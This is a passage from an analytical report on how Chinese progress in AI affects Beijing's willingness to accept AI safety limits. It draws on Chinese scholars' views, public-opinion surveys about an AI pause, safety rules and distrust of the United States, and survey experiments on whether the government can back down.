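Zhang Yue's opinion article *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (Yicai Global, 2 November 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. Zhang writes that as the two countries' capabilities get closer, their industrial competition may intensify, and that as their AI gets stronger, they have a greater need to cooperate on risk.

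Competition depends on the gap between the countries, and the need for cooperation depends on how powerful their models are, though Zhang treats changes in the two as one development. Chinese progress normally affects both. But if Chinese and American models improved at the same pace, the danger would grow while the gap stayed the same. In the worked example, *R* would rise without any change in *K*. Zhang expects both rivalry and cooperation to continue, with strict restrictions on advanced chips and military AI and more cooperation on safety testing and technical standards. Zhang predicts a greater need for agreement, which does not necessarily mean a greater willingness to make concessions.

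A 2018 Chinese-language article on autonomous weapons ties restraint to China's rise more directly. Xu Nengwu and Ge Hongchang, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, published it in the journal *Contemporary International Relations*. According to Lyle Goldstein's *China's Olive Branch to Save the World from AI Weapons* (The National Interest, 2019), they argued that China, as a rising power and a permanent member of the UN Security Council, should take an active part in arms control and act as a "responsible great power". This is a weak form of the confidence argument, in which strength brings a duty to help write the rules. Xu and Ge also wanted to stop a "hegemonic country" from writing the rules alone, and they proposed a UN framework that would bind America too.

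None of these scholars says that China will agree to a burdensome limit once it has caught up, or that catching up has made it refuse one. The debate over how near-parity affects China's position is mostly among Americans.

### How much the experts' views are worth

Most of the friendly articles appeared in English. China Daily writes for foreigners, and a Chinese scholar addressing an American panel has reason to stress cooperation. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Audrye Wong (2026) treats the Capitol Hill appearance by Xue and Zeng as part of a diplomatic offensive. She argues that China wants to set the standards for AI because the country that sets them can also strengthen its lead in technology.

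Zheng and Di wrote or spoke for Chinese readers, and both gave more attention to competing. But Zeng made his case for slowing down to a People's Daily commentator, and Xu and Ge published theirs in a Chinese journal, so these examples don't show that scholars tell foreigners one thing and each other another. Translators also choose what foreigners read. Those working for a newsletter about AI safety will pick scholars who care about safety, while those working for one about Chinese strategy are more likely to pick a provocative essay like Di's. A fair comparison would cover everything one group of scholars published in both languages over the same months.

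Censorship makes silence hard to interpret. A Chinese scholar could not easily publish an article saying that American chip controls had worked and that Beijing should now make concessions, even if many colleagues believed it. Few Chinese scholars would therefore defend the leverage argument publicly, whether or not it was true. Published views are better evidence of what the authorities tolerate. When a state newspaper prints a scientist's call to slow down, that suggests the idea is permissible, but not that Xi is considering it. Goldstein was similarly cautious about Xu and Ge's article, which he thought might be only a trial balloon.

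Closeness to power also matters, though it is hard to measure from outside. Xue advises the government, and CICIR's analysts write for officials as well as the public. Those connections make their views more relevant but leave them less free to disagree. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution stresses the importance of a "green light from the top" in Beijing. Scholars had been proposing incident channels in unofficial meetings long before Beijing gave that approval, so their enthusiasm was a poor guide to when it would act.

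Scholars' remarks are most credible when they are inconvenient to make. Cai conceded an American advantage in a state newspaper, and Zheng said China was still far behind while the country was celebrating. Zhao's report about distrust is more convenient for Beijing, because it implies that Washington should stop seeking superiority. He may well be right, but Chinese negotiators would have reason to say the same even if they didn't believe it.

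### What the Chinese public expects

The expectations argument depends on the public expecting China to win and resenting a government that stopped short. Surveys do show that Chinese people are confident about their country. OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance or share leadership* (2025) reports on a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, conducted between April and June 2025, in which 97 percent thought China was in at least a somewhat strong position in the world. The state-run Global Times found that 45 percent called China a world power that year, up from 20 percent in 2006.

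They are also confident about technology. In Tsinghua CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), respondents expected China's military strength and technological innovation to improve more over the next decade than the other fields they were asked about. Both scored 4.29, apparently out of 5, among people aged 18 to 44, while those over 60 were the most cautious.

None of these questions mentions AI. People who believe that Chinese innovation will improve rapidly may not believe that China will overtake America in AI, let alone insist on it. The best evidence on what people want concerns leadership in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that only 11 percent of Chinese respondents wanted their country to have no leading role, while the rest were divided over whether it should dominate or share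 leadership. Americans were less ambitious, with two-thirds preferring to share leadership in 2023 and 22 percent wanting to dominate. Many Chinese people might therefore be content with equal standing with America, though many others might resent it.

Questions about AI itself are rarer. The most useful come from a poll by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious. The Carter Center and Emory University polled a national sample about the United States, and the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports the results.

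| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li | April 2024, 1,028 elite students | Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems? | 35 percent yes, 43 percent no |
| Corvino and Li | Same | "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 26 percent agreed, 61 percent disagreed |
| Corvino and Li | Same | Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17 percent concerned, 64 percent not |
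| Tsinghua CISS | July and September 2025, 2,000 adults online | How threatening to China is uncontrolled general or super AI? | 2.86 out of 5 |
| Global Times | November to December 2025, 3,578 people aged 18 to 69 online | Is China already a world power? | 45 percent yes, 44 percent not entirely, 8 percent no |
| Carter Center | October 2025 to January 2026, 2,506 adults | Is the United States a threat to China's national security? | 73 percent agreed, 14 percent disagreed |
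| Carter Center | Same | Where do the two countries have common interests? | 68 percent named technological innovation |

The students who opposed a pause answered nine months before R1, when China considered itself far behind, so their opposition gives little support to the expectations argument. Corvino and Li also describe an earlier survey, by a research centre that Zeng Yi runs, in which 27 percent of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Chinese support for a pause was therefore low before China had much success to defend. Repeating the same question would show whether progress has reduced it further.

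Optimism about AI explains the students' answers better than hopes of winning the AI race do. Four in five of them thought AI would do more good than harm. In a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States, Semafor reported in *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025). People who like a technology and don't fear it have little reason to want it slowed, whoever is ahead. In 2023, Americans were more willing to pause even though their country was in the lead, with 58 to 61 percent in favour in a YouGov poll.

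The CISS survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents ranked uncontrolled AI 13th of 17 threats to China, well behind strategic competition with the United States (which scored 3.60) and a foreign technology blockade (3.28). The use of AI with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons came seventh. Uncontrolled AI also ranked below climate change, and few people will press Beijing to make sacrifices over a danger they rank that low, though the survey took place before Mythos and the accidents of 2026.

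Safety rules are much more popular than a pause. In the survey by Zeng's centre, 91 percent of respondents supported mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models that serve the public, and 85 percent of the students wanted the government to regulate AI. Beijing would probably face little opposition at home to shared tests, provided they didn't look American.

### Pride, dignity and distrust

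That condition may be hard to meet. In the CISS survey, 79 percent of respondents thought Washington was trying to contain China's development, and 85 percent supported countermeasures against American tariffs. The most common reason for supporting them was "safeguarding national dignity", ahead of protecting industries and gaining leverage in negotiations. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that the public also expects equal treatment and is willing to make sacrifices in a new trade war.

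A government facing such a public would suffer politically for appearing to give in to Washington, but it could suffer just as much if its country were far behind. These surveys don't show that people who think China is winning care more about dignity than people who think it is losing. Anyone with the original CISS data could check whether respondents with higher hopes for Chinese technology also supported countermeasures more strongly.

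Public distrust of the United States doesn't rule out support for cooperation. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that only 17 percent of respondents saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. Respondents to the Carter Center's survey most often saw common interests in trade, global security and technology, the areas where the rivalry is strongest. The 68 percent who chose technological innovation may have meant joint research or access to chips, so that figure doesn't measure support for AI safety agreements.

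News coverage can change these attitudes quickly. CISS divided its respondents into four groups and showed three of them news reports on Chinese-American trade before asking about the United States. The group that read nothing rated America at 41 out of 100, compared with 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones. Full support for trade countermeasures was 56 percent among those who read nothing and 49 percent after positive reports. A few articles probably have only a brief effect, but Beijing controls most of the news that Chinese people see and could spend months preparing them for an agreement.

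All these numbers warrant some caution. The CISS and Global Times surveys were online, which leaves out people who rarely use the internet, and one of the organisations belongs to the state. The Carter Center used a Chinese survey company and matched its sample to the population by age, sex and region. The students Corvino and Li surveyed gave their WeChat accounts to receive a small payment, so some may have worried about being identified. Corvino and Li note that the students' strong support for regulation and for cooperation with America matches government policy. Their opposition to a pause may be more trustworthy, since Beijing had no well-known position on a pause for them to repeat.

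### Can Beijing back down?

Experiments come closer than opinion surveys to showing whether the public would punish a particular concession, because researchers can give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same event. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in which respondents read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The researchers compared ways for the Chinese government to back down instead of using force.

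Four government approaches seemed to reduce public anger: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, describing China as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation, and pointing out how much a war would harm China's development. Backing down in the face of American military threats could instead make the public more hostile. HKU, Kai Quek's university, describes the study in *Faculty members* as the first large-scale experiment on managing a live international dispute, so the respondents had a real case in mind.

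Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, measuring approval of the government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. Besides the results on explicit and vague threats described earlier, a summary of the paper lists two about propaganda. Approval rose when the government linked restraint now to success later, and appeals to China's history of injustice at foreign hands also made people more favourable to diplomacy.

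The first of these results fits poorly with the expectations argument. A government can more easily persuade people to wait when they are sure their country is rising. Beijing could present a six-month pause as a wise delay on the way to leadership, and confidence in Chinese AI would make that claim more believable. A permanent ceiling would be much harder to justify this way, because it rules out the later success that makes the restraint acceptable.

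Quek and Johnston's results also bear on how Washington should ask for limits. Agreeing to a limit through the United Nations would probably look less like surrender than agreeing to an American demand, which may be one reason Beijing prefers the UN as a channel. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead through pressure might persuade China's leaders that they can't catch up, but also make it more humiliating for them to say so. However, chip controls are far milder than military threats, and the experiment did not test them.

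One of the successful justifications, that restraint is good for development, would work badly for AI. Leaders could use it to defend avoiding a war, because that protects China's economy. But limiting AI could slow development, so critics could use the same argument against an agreement.

### From island disputes to AI agreements

The experiments concern territory, which Chinese schools and media have taught people since childhood to feel strongly about. A dispute over islands also has a visible loser. Few people would notice if Beijing accepted a threshold for testing models or a limit on computing power, and fewer could say which side had gained more. A technical AI concession would therefore probably hurt Beijing's standing with the public less than the concessions in these scenarios, unless foreign politicians boast about it, as Trump and Bessent have shown they might.

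Respondents in an experiment also hear the government's explanation with little counterargument. In reality, nationalist commentators could call an AI limit a betrayal, although censors could remove their posts. Public approval ratings are weak evidence of the objections Xi would hear in private from generals, ministers and company heads. They know more about the capability gap than the public and would lose more from a cap.

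Frances Yaping Wang studied 19 diplomatic crises over Chinese territorial disputes, including the one in 2016 after an international tribunal ruled on the Philippines' case against China in the South China Sea. *The Dog That Barks* (University of Notre Dame, 2018) presents her argument that China's loud media campaign that year served to calm militant opinion and make room for a moderate policy. If she is right, angry Chinese coverage of an American AI proposal doesn't always mean that Beijing is about to refuse it.

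Public anger can also be useful to a government. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Andrew Chubb (2026) reconstructs the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China seized from Philippine control. He finds that a wave of online nationalism helped deter Philippine resistance by making Chinese threats more vivid, and that the state's visible efforts to manage the anger reassured foreigners that Beijing could still hold back. Chinese negotiators who say that their public would never accept an AI limit may be describing a real constraint or trying to get better terms.

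Experiments could also show whether the public would hold Beijing to an agreement. *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, by Enze Han and Fu, uses a survey experiment with eight versions of events to study disapproval of leaders who promise restraint and then escalate. If Chinese people also punish this, a published promise to limit AI would be a little more credible, because breaking it would hurt leaders politically at home. The effect would be small for secret violations, which worry American negotiators most.

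### The effect of technological success

None of these studies measures how success in AI affects support for an agreement, but *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* comes near the subject. Its experiment reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with America in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those people became more willing to give their personal data to private companies, and differences by sex and education suggested that nationalism was the likely reason. Reminding people of the race can evidently make them readier to help their own side. But participants weren't told that China was winning or asked about limits on AI.

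In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang gave Chinese respondents information that made American politics look more divided, then asked about Chinese foreign policy. This makes the United States seem weaker rather than China stronger. A Chinese AI breakthrough might produce a different reaction, since people can feel proud of an achievement without feeling that the other country has become an easy target.

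A survey experiment could test the confidence and expectations arguments fairly simply, though it would be harder to get permission to ask Chinese citizens whether their government should make concessions. Researchers could tell half of their respondents that Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with the best American models, and the other half that Chinese models were eight months behind. Both statements have some support, so no one would be deceived. Half of each group would then read about a limit that stopped both countries at the same level, and the other half about one that preserved the American lead. People told that China had nearly caught up should be more willing to accept the equal limit if the confidence argument is right, and less willing if the expectations argument is right. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would take about 1,600 people in each of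 the four groups, or some 6,400 in all, roughly three times the size of the CISS survey.
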